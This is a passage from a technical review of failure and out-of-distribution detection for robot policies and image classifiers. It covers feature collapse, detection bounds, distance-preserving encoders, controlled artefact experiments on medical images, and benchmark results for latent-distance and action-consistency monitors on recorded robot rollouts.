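The residual rises 26-fold because it compares the decoder's picture with the camera image. With a worse decoder, whose normal error was 0.1 per pixel, the residual would only roughly double, from 0.01 to 0.0196, and ordinary variation between scenes might hide the increase.

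The arm's behaviour does not reveal the failure either, because the arm moves smoothly to the old spot. Agia describes such failures, in which a policy "may confidently place an object in the wrong location". He distinguishes them from erratic behaviour, which a comparison of successive plans can detect, and argues that catching them requires watching the robot for longer.

### When the latent keeps a trace

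Real encoders seldom give two different images exactly the same latent, so the argument must also cover test and familiar latents whose distributions are only similar. The total variation distance δ between the two distributions is the largest difference, over all sets of latents, between the probability that a test latent falls in the set and the probability that a familiar latent does. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

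Any alarm rule on the latent amounts to choosing a set of latents that trigger the alarm. The probability of that set under familiar latents is the false-alarm rate a, and its probability under test latents is the detection rate. By the definition of δ,

detection rate ≤ a + δ.

At a false-alarm rate of 5% and a distance δ of 0.1, no detector on the latent can catch more than 15% of the test cases. This bound is a general result from hypothesis testing. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses it to limit what an attacker can learn from synthetic data. Averaging the bound over all false-alarm rates limits the AUROC to 1/2 + δ − δ²/2, which is 0.595 for δ = 0.1. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the same expression for the best possible detector of machine-written text.

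Suppose the encoder in the bowl example has a third feature that responds weakly to the plate. In familiar scenes it varies like a standard Gaussian, and moving the plate shifts its mean by a quarter of a standard deviation. The total variation distance is then about 0.1. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best detector catches only about 8% of the moved plates, well below the bound of 15%.

A monitor that combines many steps can do better, because small differences add up. The same work on text detection shows that with n independent samples the distance is at least 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2), which reaches 0.9 after about 600 samples if δ = 0.1. But successive camera frames of a stationary plate are far from independent, so 600 frames provide much less evidence than 600 separate scenes. If δ is exactly zero for the whole sequence of latents, adding more frames does not help.

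### Scores outside the argument

The proof applies only to scores that depend on the observation solely through z. This excludes pixel residuals and scores that use a separately trained encoder. It may also exclude scores computed from an early layer of the policy's own encoder, because that layer can contain information that later layers remove.

Dropout inside the encoder may give different latents to two observations that share one under the trained weights. Suppose two units both respond to the plate's displacement with the value u, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. Without dropout, the result is zero wherever the plate is. With a dropout rate of 0.1, one unit sometimes drops out without the other, and the variance of the result is 0.111 × (u² + u²) = 0.22u². This is 50 at u = 15 and zero at the plate's usual position, where u = 0. Changing the encoder's weights in other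 ways can have the same effect. If no unit responds to the plate, silencing units reveals nothing about its displacement.

Escaping the proof therefore doesn't guarantee detection, and separately trained policies can still all agree on the plate's old spot.

### Why training discards information

Van Amersfoort et al. (2020) gave this problem its usual name, feature collapse, in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. The paper introduced DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), an image classifier whose uncertainty is the distance from an input's features to the nearest class centre. They illustrate collapse with inputs that have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard Gaussian. The label is the sign of x₁, with occasional random flips. The best classifier ignores x₂, so training gives the encoder no reason to keep it. The input (1,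 1000) lies a thousand standard deviations from the training mean along x₂, but an encoder that keeps only x₁ gives it the same features as (1, 0). They note that collapse can help accuracy while hurting OOD detection.

Training would tend to suppress the encoder's response to x₂, because x₂ varied and responding to it would have added noise to the predictions. A plate that never moved had a constant position, so the demonstrations give training no reason to preserve or suppress a response to it. Whether the encoder represents the plate's position therefore depends on the network's design, its starting weights, any earlier training, and penalties such as weight decay, which shrinks weights that serve no purpose.

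Some training objectives directly push features together. Deep kernel learning, for example, puts a Gaussian process on top of a neural encoder, so predictions depend on how similar the inputs' features are. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows that once the model fits the data, the part of the loss that still varies is log |K + σ²I|, where K contains the similarities between training inputs and σ² is the noise. For two inputs with similarity k and σ² = 0.1, the determinant is 1.1² − k². Its logarithm is 0.19 when the features are far apart (k = 0) and −1.56 when they coincide (k = 1), so moving them together lowers the loss. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, the encoder squeezes the plane almost onto a line, and a point from a region with no training data maps onto one of the classes.

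They then compared encoders with and without a constraint against collapse. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and had to distinguish them from SVHN, a set of house-number images. One deep kernel method's AUROC fell from 0.959 with the constraint to 0.498, no better than chance, without it. Another's fell from 0.958 to 0.876. The constrained and unconstrained encoders also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference. The pressure from the determinant is also specific to Gaussian processes, and a robot policy trained to imitate demonstrations has no such term in its loss.

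Evidence from ordinary classifiers is less direct. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) argues that supervised training removes information about the domain an image comes from. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, a supervised model's output confidence wrongly accepted 53.0% of out-of-domain images on the Colon dataset. A filter based on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model trained without labels, accepted none. The images therefore contained the information, but this doesn't prove that the supervised model's features had lost it, because output confidence may be a poor way to extract it.

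Accuracy doesn't reveal collapse either. In *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained two small networks on a toy problem, one with an extra layer designed to keep the latents spread out. Both classified about 99% of the points correctly, but the features of the two classes overlapped in the ordinary network and were better separated in the one with the extra layer.

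### Encoders that preserve distances

The proposed cure is to constrain the encoder so that different inputs keep different latents. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, write the constraint as

K_L · d(o₁, o₂) ≤ d(h(o₁), h(o₂)) ≤ K_U · d(o₁, o₂)

for every pair of inputs, where d measures distance among inputs or among latents, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The left side makes the encoder sensitive. Two different observations can't share a latent, so the exact form of the shared-encoder argument no longer applies. The right side keeps the encoder smooth, which helps it generalise. An encoder that satisfies both is called bi-Lipschitz.

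DUQ approximates this with a gradient penalty, an extra loss that grows as the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the input moves away from 1. The penalty can be zero even when the encoder has collapsed. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere but ignores x₂. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty has no effect in some directions and call their explanation of why it works speculative.

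The 2021 deep kernel model, DUE, and Mukhoti and colleagues' method, DDU, instead use residual layers, which add a correction r(z) to their input z. Spectral normalisation limits how fast r can change. If r stretches distances by at most a factor c < 1, the layer's outputs are at least (1 − c) times as far apart as its inputs. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, an encoder of ten such layers may still shrink a distance to 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of its original size.

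A continuous encoder that maps all 256 by 256 colour images, each made of 196,608 numbers, to a latent of a few hundred numbers must give some different images the same latent. At best, it can keep images distinct within a smaller set, such as those a camera would plausibly record.

Pixel distance also gives small objects as little weight as a pixel residual does. In the bowl example, moving the plate produces the same pixel distance as brightening the entire image by 0.1, since 0.04 × 0.5² = 0.1². A distance-preserving encoder therefore guarantees the same minimum response to both changes, though only moving the plate requires a new action.

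The approach works well on standard OOD tests. DDU fits one Gaussian per class to the constrained features. Mukhoti and colleagues report an AUROC of 97.86% for separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN, against 97.73% for an ensemble of five networks and 94.44% for the output entropy of a single ordinary network. In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous, were tested on pictures of clothing. The densities of digits and clothing overlapped in two networks without the constraint but not in the constrained one.

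*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports difficulty training DUQ on larger datasets, attributes this to the gradient penalty, and replaces the penalty with spectral normalisation. DUQ and DDU are both still available, including in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation.

The results are much worse when the scores are used to detect failures. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each score separated wrong predictions from right ones on test images corrupted in 15 ways at five strengths. DDU had an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.782 for an ordinary network's output entropy, 0.850 for an ensemble and 0.866 for dropout. They also trained networks to label every pixel of simulated driving scenes,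 and varied the time of day and the rain. On this task, DDU scored 0.467, slightly worse than chance, and output entropy scored 0.854.

One constrained method, SNGP, did better, reaching 0.833 on the corrupted photographs. It puts an approximate Gaussian process on a spectrally normalised encoder and takes its uncertainty from the predictions rather than from feature density. Postels and colleagues argue that distance or density alone is a weak guide to errors because features contain much information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct.

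They also varied the strength of the constraint, using handwritten digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. If collapse is the main problem, a stronger constraint should give better uncertainty. For DUQ, stronger penalties went with worse scores, with a correlation of −0.83. Only a method that trains a decoder to reconstruct the input from the features showed a clear positive correlation, at 0.76. Detecting some failures therefore requires keeping more information in the latent, but this doesn't determine which changes in the latent should trigger an alarm.

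### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish two problems and try to measure each. The first is feature collapse, in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs have nearly the same features and so are indistinguishable. The second is irrelevant features, which vary for reasons unrelated to the distribution shift and obscure the few features that reveal it.

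Their simplest example of collapse is a classifier trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate on those classes, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats, because telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that tells cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

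For larger models, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an Oracle, on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features. A real monitor has no such labels, so they treat the Oracle's performance as a ceiling and its remaining error as irreducible. The ceiling is only approximate, because a linear classifier may miss a difference that a curved boundary would capture. The total variation bound, by contrast, holds for every detector.

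To measure how much irrelevant features hurt detection, they gave the Mahalanobis distance a similar advantage. They applied PCA to familiar and unfamiliar features together and kept the number of components that worked best for each unfamiliar dataset. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But the components chosen to detect ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of unfamiliar classes, worsened detection of textures and of plant and animal photographs. An engineer can't select components this way without knowing in advance how the world will change.

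They found a related conflict in density estimation. When they gradually replaced the covariance in the Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix, the fit to the familiar data got worse but detection improved.

Larger models reduce the problem slowly. The largest encoder tested, a version of DINOv2, still had more than 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical score remained well below the Oracle. Training on examples of unfamiliar images didn't solve the problem either. It improved detection on most benchmarks of new classes but reduced the classifier's accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar classes. A similar loss would be serious for a robot, because the policy would get worse as the monitor improved.

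For robots, the numbers Li and colleagues report don't fully support their conclusion that the features of supervised classifiers are fundamentally unsuited to OOD detection. A monitor with an irreducible error of 5% could still be useful, and most of the gap they measured in the largest model came from choosing the wrong features rather than from missing ones. A policy that has to output exact positions may also need to retain more of the scene than a classifier that outputs one of three labels. However, their task was only to recognise unfamiliar classes, not to predict failures.

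### When a discarded change is harmless

However, if the same action succeeds in both o and o′, equal scores for the two scenes are correct. For example, a new tablecloth that leaves the latent unchanged causes neither a failure nor a false alarm. Römer and colleagues built their novelty score on the policy's own encoder for this reason. The DUQ paper likewise concedes that whether a model should ignore x₂ depends on what x₂ represents. A model is right to ignore even an extreme value if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, but an extreme value in a patient's medical data should raise an alarm.

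*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) turns this idea into a training method. A simulated robot learned to put a red block into a bowl from 300 demonstrations, with the colours of the table and bowl changing slightly after every hundred. A detector that tests whether successive latents appear to come from one distribution reacted soon after the first change. The ordinary policy did much worse when tested with new colours. Majumdar then trained the placing network to do the task while keeping the detector's output low. The colour changes in the training sequence no longer triggered the detector, and the resulting policy handled the new colours well. The encoder became more reliable by discarding the colour information that a novelty score would have used.

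The result depends on the change being irrelevant to the action. If the bowl's position had varied between demonstrations, the encoder would have had to keep it for the task. Majumdar also warns that the demonstrations varied only the blue and green components of the colours, so an encoder could learn to ignore those and still fail when the red component changes. A monitor that relies on this invariance works when the encoder ignores only harmless changes. In the moved-plate case, the encoder ignores a change that matters, and nothing in the latent shows which situation the robot is in.

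Another objection is that exact collapse may be rare in practice, especially in large policies that start from pretrained vision models. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a detector that estimates task progress from a VLA's internal features. The estimate stalls when the robot enters an OOD state. The detector's AUROC was 0.796 on one group of tasks and 0.833 on a second group, which the supervised baselines had not trained on. The features come from the first layer of the policy's language model, which may have lost less information than later layers.

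Displaced objects, the case closest to the moved plate, can also change the latents. In *Dreaming the Unseen* (2026), a real robot's policy compares the latents it observes with those a world model predicted. The difference crossed the alarm threshold when objects shifted during three tasks, including stacking blocks and pouring tea, though each task needed its own threshold. The encoder had therefore kept some information about position. Training with a world model may have encouraged this, since predicting a scene requires more detail than choosing an action.

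These results suggest another explanation for some failures. The latent may contain the plate's new position while the action head ignores it, because that position never mattered in the demonstrations used for training. The arm then goes to the old spot, but a score such as the Mahalanobis distance can still increase because it doesn't depend on the action head.

To find out which explanation fits a given policy, engineers can run a test like Li and colleagues' Oracle. They would record latents with the plate in its usual place and in new places, then train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier succeeds on scenes it has not trained on, the latent contains the information and a better score could use it. If several kinds of classifier all stay close to chance, a better score is unlikely to help, and the monitor needs another source of information. The test does not cover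 changes that the engineers did not think to stage.

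## Controlled experiments on image models

Researchers can test whether a score reacts to a particular change by adding that change to otherwise ordinary inputs and comparing the scores with and without it. They have mostly done this with image classifiers, because adding a coloured square to a thousand pictures is much easier than staging a thousand robot scenes. Robot monitors use many of the same scores, so these experiments can reveal weaknesses that a policy's monitor may share.

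Experiments on image classifiers can't show what happens during a rollout, since a classifier gives one answer per image and takes no actions. A robot's mistake changes the images its camera records next, which gives the monitor more chances to react. Results for scores based on class probabilities also carry over less directly, because most policies output movements instead.

### Red ink and black ink

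In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the colour of an unfamiliar object affects how well detectors find it. They used photographs of skin lesions, which sometimes contain ink marks or a colour chart. They trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign lesions on 25,266 photographs without ink, charts or rulers. They then labelled the ink or charts in other photographs by colour, and counted a colour as similar to the lesions if its red, green and blue values were close to those of the average lesion, a reddish brown. Red ink counted as similar, while green, purple and black ink did not.

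The whole study covered 40 detection methods in 3,795 settings on seven benchmarks, which also included chest X-rays, metal nuts and pills. The researchers used three network architectures and averaged the main results over 25 training runs with different random seeds.

The Mahalanobis distance was better at telling photographs with ink from those without when the ink was red, with an AUROC 31.5% higher than for black ink. The AUROC was 0.770 for red ink and 0.636 for the three dissimilar inks together. Red ink also scored higher than the dissimilar inks in the other two architectures, at 0.800 against 0.524 in one and 0.795 against 0.694 in the other. The study's title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

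The classifier's accuracy fell on photographs with the inks that the score tended to miss, by about 20 percentage points for purple ink and 9 points for black ink. In slides on the same work, Anthony and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 90.8% on familiar images and 74.3% on OOD ones.

The evidence on red ink is limited, however, because only 22 photographs had red ink alone. The published confidence intervals account for variation between training runs but not for the choice of photographs. By a common approximation, the standard error from sampling 22 images is about 0.06, so the gap of 0.134 is only about twice the standard error. The metal nuts add little evidence because there are only eight images of each ink colour, and two of the inks are almost equally close to the colour of the nuts.

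### Changing only the colour

Red and black ink might also differ in thickness or position. To rule out such differences, Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts while keeping their texture. Turning red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.967 to 0.938. Giving green, blue, black and grey charts the colour of a lesion raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. Editing artefacts would probably have shifted both results in the same direction, so the colour itself seems to be responsible. But both changes are much smaller than the gap between red and black ink, and the study did not recolour the ink itself.

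In the chest X-ray experiment, the researchers also changed the training images. The classifiers had to recognise an enlarged heart, and the heart appears bright on an X-ray. The researchers first added squares of varying brightness, covering 1% of the image, to the test X-rays. AUROC fell by 6.31% on average from the brightest squares to the darkest. They then darkened the heart in every training image and trained new classifiers. The trend reversed, and AUROC fell by 4.28% from the darkest squares to the brightest.

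This shows that the training images determine which squares are easy to detect. It doesn't prove that the classifier's focus on the heart is the reason, since darkening the hearts also changed the images' overall statistics. An experiment that kept the images fixed and changed only what the classifier had to recognise would distinguish between the two explanations.

### A change that the score discounts

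Anthony and colleagues propose that the Mahalanobis distance misses dissimilar colours because it gives too little weight to the directions in which colour shifts the latent. They applied PCA to the training latents and measured how well each direction separated similar from dissimilar artefacts. Directions with larger variance in training tended to separate the colours better (rank correlation 0.47). The distance divides by variance, so a large shift along such a direction can add little to the score, like the shift of 10 that scored only 1 in the earlier example.

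Unlike in feature collapse, the latent does register the colour here, and a different score could make use of it.

The explanation is probably incomplete. Dividing by variance shrinks the contribution of a shift but can't make it negative. If black ink moved the latent further from the mean than red ink along the high-variance directions, and equally far along all the others, black ink would still score higher. For black ink to score lower, it must either move the latent less along the low-variance directions or move the latent back towards the training mean.

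### Dropout, ensembles and separate detectors

The table compares several detectors on the skin photographs. Anthony and colleagues chose the best setting for each kind of artefact after seeing the results, including which of 66 layers supplied the latent for the Mahalanobis distance. A monitor in deployment has to use a layer chosen in advance. In some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

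| Detector (AUROC) | Red ink | Other inks | Red, orange or yellow charts | Other charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.954 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| Ensemble of five classifiers | 0.731 | 0.724 | 0.612 | 0.592 |
| Dropout, 30 passes | 0.704 | 0.692 | 0.593 | 0.568 |

Dropout and the ensemble were much less sensitive to colour. On the dissimilar inks, the ensemble did better than the Mahalanobis distance. But dropout and the ensemble were both poor at detecting charts of any colour, which the distance detected easily. The ensemble's score was the highest class probability in its prediction, not the disagreement between its members, so these results are only indirect evidence about disagreement.

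The same pattern held more broadly. AUROC fell from similar to dissimilar artefacts by an average of 0.071 for methods that use hidden features and 0.015 for methods that use the classifier's output or last hidden layer.

Most detectors with their own networks also lost accuracy on dissimilar colours. Two of them use neither the classifier nor its diagnoses. Deep SVDD trains a separate encoder to map familiar images close to a single point and scores an image by its distance from that point. Foreign patch interpolation trains a network to spot patches pasted in from other images. Their results suggest that part of the bias comes from the training images, which all the detectors share, and not only from the classifier's encoder. RealNVP, a density model that Anthony and colleagues also class as external, did worse on dissimilar colours too, but they trained it on the classifier's own features,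 so its result can't show whether the bias arises outside the encoder.

Only the diffusion model's AUROC didn't drop in any of the three tests on skin photographs. This method adds noise to an image, removes it, and measures how much the pixels differ from the original. It took about 4.8 seconds per image, too slow for a monitor that has to keep up with a moving arm, while the Mahalanobis distance took 0.012 seconds.

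### Two attempts at a remedy

Anthony and colleagues first tried colour jitter, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. Light jitter left the classifier's accuracy almost unchanged and raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance to 0.856 for red ink and 0.709 for the other inks, but the gap between them grew slightly, from 0.133 to 0.146. Heavy jitter reduced the gap only to 0.122 and lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Both settings made the ensemble worse at detecting red ink.

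The other remedy was to delete from every latent the five directions that best separated the colours before computing the score. This raised the AUROC for dissimilar inks from 0.636 to 0.758, close to the figure for red ink, which hardly changed, at 0.775. It added only about two milliseconds per image. The researchers had chosen the directions using colour charts, but the improvement carried over to a different kind of object.

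However, choosing those directions required images of unfamiliar objects labelled by colour. Li and colleagues needed the same kind of advance knowledge to select the best components. Deleting ten directions instead of five lowered AUROC to 0.537 for red ink and 0.594 for the others. For XOOD-M, another feature-based detector, deleting the five directions made detection worse for both groups of inks.

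All these classifiers started from random weights, and the study left out detectors built on foundation models such as CLIP because those models' training data might have included the test images. VLAs, however, start from pretrained vision models, which were trained on a much wider range of colours and objects, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a robot policy.

### The training recipe changes the detector

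Colour jitter altered the results of detectors whose formulas had not changed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) studied how training affects detector results on a larger scale. It compared 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods, and tested 21 detectors on each classifier using eight sets of OOD images.

A more accurate classifier does not always support better OOD detection, though engineers often assume it does. Averaged over all detectors and image sets, AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the standard recipe, which classifies 76.19% of images correctly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to that level and −0.082 above it, so detection got slightly worse as accuracy improved further.

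Neither half of this pattern is very strong. Most of the classifiers below the standard level came from adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, so the rise may partly reflect that one method. The correlation of −0.082 is close to zero, so the data better support the claim that accuracy stops predicting detection than the claim that accuracy harms it.

The differences between detectors are more useful for someone building a monitor. No detector was best under every training recipe. Detection with ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, declined markedly among the more accurate classifiers, but detection with GRAM, which uses statistics from several layers, hardly declined. Two of the recipes that hurt detection were MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Both squeezed the latents into a smaller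 region and increased the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

A narrow training set may add to the problem. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) links the loss of domain information under supervised training to the use of images from only one domain. Demonstrations recorded in one laboratory are similarly narrow, although a policy trained on them outputs movements rather than classes.

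Engineers therefore need to retest a robot's monitor whenever they retrain the policy it monitors. Recalibrating the conformal threshold is not enough, because that restores only the false-alarm rate. An increase in the policy's success rate after retraining doesn't show that the monitor still works.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong diagnoses

The 2026 studies mainly measured how well scores detect unfamiliar images. In 2024, Anthony and Kamnitsas had also measured how well scores detect wrong answers, using breast ultrasound images with annotations and skin photographs with rulers. They removed artefacts rather than adding them, covering the annotation or ruler in each of 478 images with pixels from elsewhere in the same image, and ran the classifier on both versions. If the diagnosis changed, the artefact was probably the cause, assuming the edit itself had no effect.

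The comparison showed that an artefact can make a classifier more confident, even in a wrong diagnosis. This may be because a ruler or written mark happens to resemble a pattern that the classifier associates with one of the diagnoses. Scores based on the output are then similar to those for familiar images.

On the skin photographs, the Mahalanobis distance detected rulers with an AUROC of 0.769, while output confidence, dropout and an ensemble were near chance, between 0.493 and 0.499. The distance was slightly worse than the other three at detecting wrong diagnoses, with an AUROC of 0.621 compared with about 0.64. Its disadvantage was much larger in the ultrasound results given earlier.

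Anthony and Kamnitsas then used the scores to discard predictions. Filtering by output confidence made the remaining diagnoses more accurate but left the proportion of images with artefacts about the same. Among the remaining images with artefacts, a larger share than before filtering had a correct diagnosis only because of the artefact. Such diagnoses count as successes in a test of failure detection, even though they might become wrong if the artefact appeared with a different disease. Filtering by the Mahalanobis distance removed more of the unfamiliar images, but the remaining diagnoses were sometimes less accurate than before. They considered the predictions that passed both filters the most trustworthy, but using both discarded more predictions.

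### From planted changes to deployment

When two versions of an image differ only in a change the experimenter made, any difference between their scores must come from that change. Controlled experiments are therefore good at establishing causes, while recordings of ordinary use rarely allow such a clean comparison. But the experimenter chooses which changes to make and how many images get each one, so the results don't show how often a robot or a clinic will encounter those changes.

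How often each kind of change occurs can matter more than the choice of score. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of cases with one kind of change and 20% with another. It catches 74% overall if the first kind makes up nine tenths of all cases, but only 26% if it makes up one tenth. In the collection that Anthony and colleagues labelled, purple and black, the colours that were hard to detect, accounted for 98% of the photographs with a single ink colour. A clinic with different pens would have a different mix, and the mix for a robot can be learned only from records of its own use.

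## Latent distance and density scores on recorded robot rollouts

Researchers run a policy many times, save what it observed, label each rollout a success or a failure, and compute every score on the same recordings. Unlike edited photographs, these recordings show how scores behave while a policy acts. Researchers still choose the tasks and stage many of the changes, but the failures come from the policy's own behaviour.

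### One set of recordings, many detectors

This design tests every detector on the same failures, so none ranks higher because it happened to get easier ones. Other groups can also reuse the recordings. For example, Römer and colleagues took the rollouts for two of their five tasks from data published by Agia and colleagues.

Replay also allows researchers to test detectors that are too slow to run on a moving robot. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compared its monitor with three such methods, which need 32 samples per step, by running them afterwards on stored observations. Xu and colleagues left STAC, which checks successive plans, out of their hardware tests because of its delay.

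The drawback of using recordings is that an alarm can't change what the robot does. If the score crosses its threshold at step 60, the recorded arm carries on, so the recording can't show whether stopping it would have saved the task. The labels are also crude. If a policy misses a grasp, tries again and succeeds, the rollout counts as a success, so an alarm at the missed grasp counts as false, even if an operator would have wanted it. Seligmann and colleagues don't mark a moment of failure because they consider it arbitrary when a policy can retry.

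### Density scores without failure data

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores in a framework they call FAIL-Detect. Five use only the latents, two combine the latents with planned actions, and two use only the actions. None requires recorded failures. The image encoder was trained together with the policy.

The researchers trained a separate policy for each of six tasks. Four tasks were simulated, including putting a square nut on a peg and moving a can between bins. The other two, folding a towel and wiping up a spill, used a real robot. In each simulated task, they ran a flow-matching policy 1,000 times in familiar conditions and 2,000 times with the camera raised by 10 centimetres partway through. They also ran a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise, 125 and 250 times respectively. Each test set on the real robot had only 20 or 50 rollouts.

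logpZO came out best. With the flow-matching policies, it reached the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons and won nine or ten of them (the paper gives both counts). RND, which here also saw the planned actions, reached the top three in ten and won two. PCA-KMeans reached the top three in three and never won. On the real robot, logpZO won seven of 12 comparisons.

The 16 comparisons are really eight settings, each graded by two kinds of accuracy. One is balanced accuracy. The other, weighted accuracy, is

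β × TPR + (1 − β) × TNR,

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates and β is the share of rollouts that succeeded. The flow-matching policy succeeded in 98% of the familiar can rollouts, so the true positive rate gets 98% of the weight there. A monitor that flagged every rollout would score 0.98, against a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Xu and colleagues note that logpZO does especially well on weighted accuracy, while RND is better at balancing the two kinds of error. An engineer who cares about false alarms has less reason to prefer logpZO than the count of wins suggests.

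The best score in each setting reached an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These scores were chosen after the results were known, so a score chosen in advance would probably be somewhat less accurate.

Some settings also contain very few failures. The diffusion policy succeeded in 98% of 125 familiar can rollouts. That leaves two or three failures, so detecting one more changes the true positive rate by at least 33 percentage points. The towel policy failed in only two of 50 familiar rollouts before anyone disturbed it. The large simulated sets for the flow-matching policies are therefore much better evidence than the others.

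### A novelty score combined with action entropy

Römer and colleagues tested the two halves of FIPER separately and together. The three simulated tasks were sorting blocks (400 test rollouts), stacking blocks (800) and pushing a T-shaped object (300). The two real tasks were folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table, with 20 test rollouts each. The researchers created unfamiliar conditions through changes such as different block sizes or rope positions. Each policy had its own image encoder, which produced latents of 64 to 512 numbers.

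The table gives averages over the five tasks. The first three scores use the policy's latents.

| Score | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-KMeans | 99% | 24% | 0.61 |
| logpZO | 55% | 84% | 0.69 |
| RND on the frozen encoder | 89% | 45% | 0.67 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 92% | 56% | 0.74 |
| RND and entropy together | 92% | 65% | 0.78 |

logpZO and RND have nearly the same balanced accuracy but make opposite errors. logpZO misses almost half the failures, and RND flags more than half the successes. RND suits a system in which a second signal can veto its alarms, which is how FIPER uses it.

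Römer and colleagues built RND on the policy's encoder partly to keep irrelevant visual detail from setting off false alarms. RND performed significantly worse on the raw camera images, though they give no figures. The experiment measured only overall performance, so it doesn't rule out that some failures came from changes the encoder had filtered out.

In one perturbation, they rotated the rope about its own axis, which changes how it bends but barely changes how it looks. No image-based score could detect this cause of failure, whichever encoder it used. The problem becomes visible only after the robot lays one end down and the rope springs back. Two of the ten pretzel failures happened this way.

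Requiring both scores to be high mainly removes false alarms. With the same type of threshold, raising an alarm when either score was high caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successes. Requiring both still flagged 35% of successes, although the nominal false-alarm rates ranged from 1% to 10%. Most test rollouts were in unfamiliar conditions, and this type of threshold does not guarantee a false-alarm rate even in familiar ones. A proper conformal band flagged only 16% of successes but caught only 72% of failures, giving the same balanced accuracy as requiring both scores to be high.

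### Distances in the last layer of two VLAs

The policies in those two studies were small and each did one task. Seligmann and colleagues tested latent distance on two fine-tuned VLAs, π0.5 (3.6 billion parameters) and X-VLA (0.9 billion).

Both produce actions by starting from random noise and refining it over several passes, so the network's features vary with the noise even when the scene stays the same. To prevent this, Seligmann and colleagues draw one noise vector, use it for every observation, and read the features on the first pass, when the policy would receive pure noise anyway. Just before the output, the network has a vector of 1,024 numbers, called a token, for each action in the chunk. The researchers compute a separate mean and covariance from the training data for each position in the chunk. The score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance among the tokens.

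The score depends on the scene only through the policy's own network, so the shared-encoder argument applies to it. It is also computed from features taken after nearly all of the action head's layers, where more information could have been lost than at the encoder's output. But Seligmann and colleagues point out that these features accumulate values from all the earlier layers, including some that the final layer learns to discard. An unusual scene can therefore raise the distance without changing the action.

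Their second score, action-chunk consistency, doesn't use latents. It compares the unexecuted part of the robot's last plan with the new plan for the same moments, divides the difference by the robot's speed, and smooths the result over time. Their full monitor raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold.

They grade the scores by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of failures that raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, and the area averages precision over all levels of recall. A score that perfectly separates failures from successes has an area of 1, and a score unrelated to failure has an area roughly equal to the share of rollouts that failed.

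On LIBERO-Plus, with about 9,600 simulated rollouts per policy, latent distance averaged 0.87 for X-VLA and 0.64 for π0.5. Action-chunk consistency did better on both, at 0.96 and 0.75. Combining the two gave 0.94 and 0.72, slightly below consistency alone. The combination detected failures faster than consistency alone, but only for X-VLA. On a measure of detection time that penalises missed failures (lower is better), adding latent distance reduced the score from 0.27 to 0.18 for X-VLA but barely changed it for π0.5, from 0.46 to 0.47.

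The six real tasks included stacking blocks, putting red blocks in a drawer and moving a carrot between toy pots. Each task had between 62 and 235 test rollouts per policy. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve next to the failure rate, which is roughly the area expected from an uninformative score.

| Task | X-VLA: failure rate | X-VLA: latent distance | X-VLA: action consistency | π0.5: failure rate | π0.5: latent distance | π0.5: action consistency |
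|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Drawer | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
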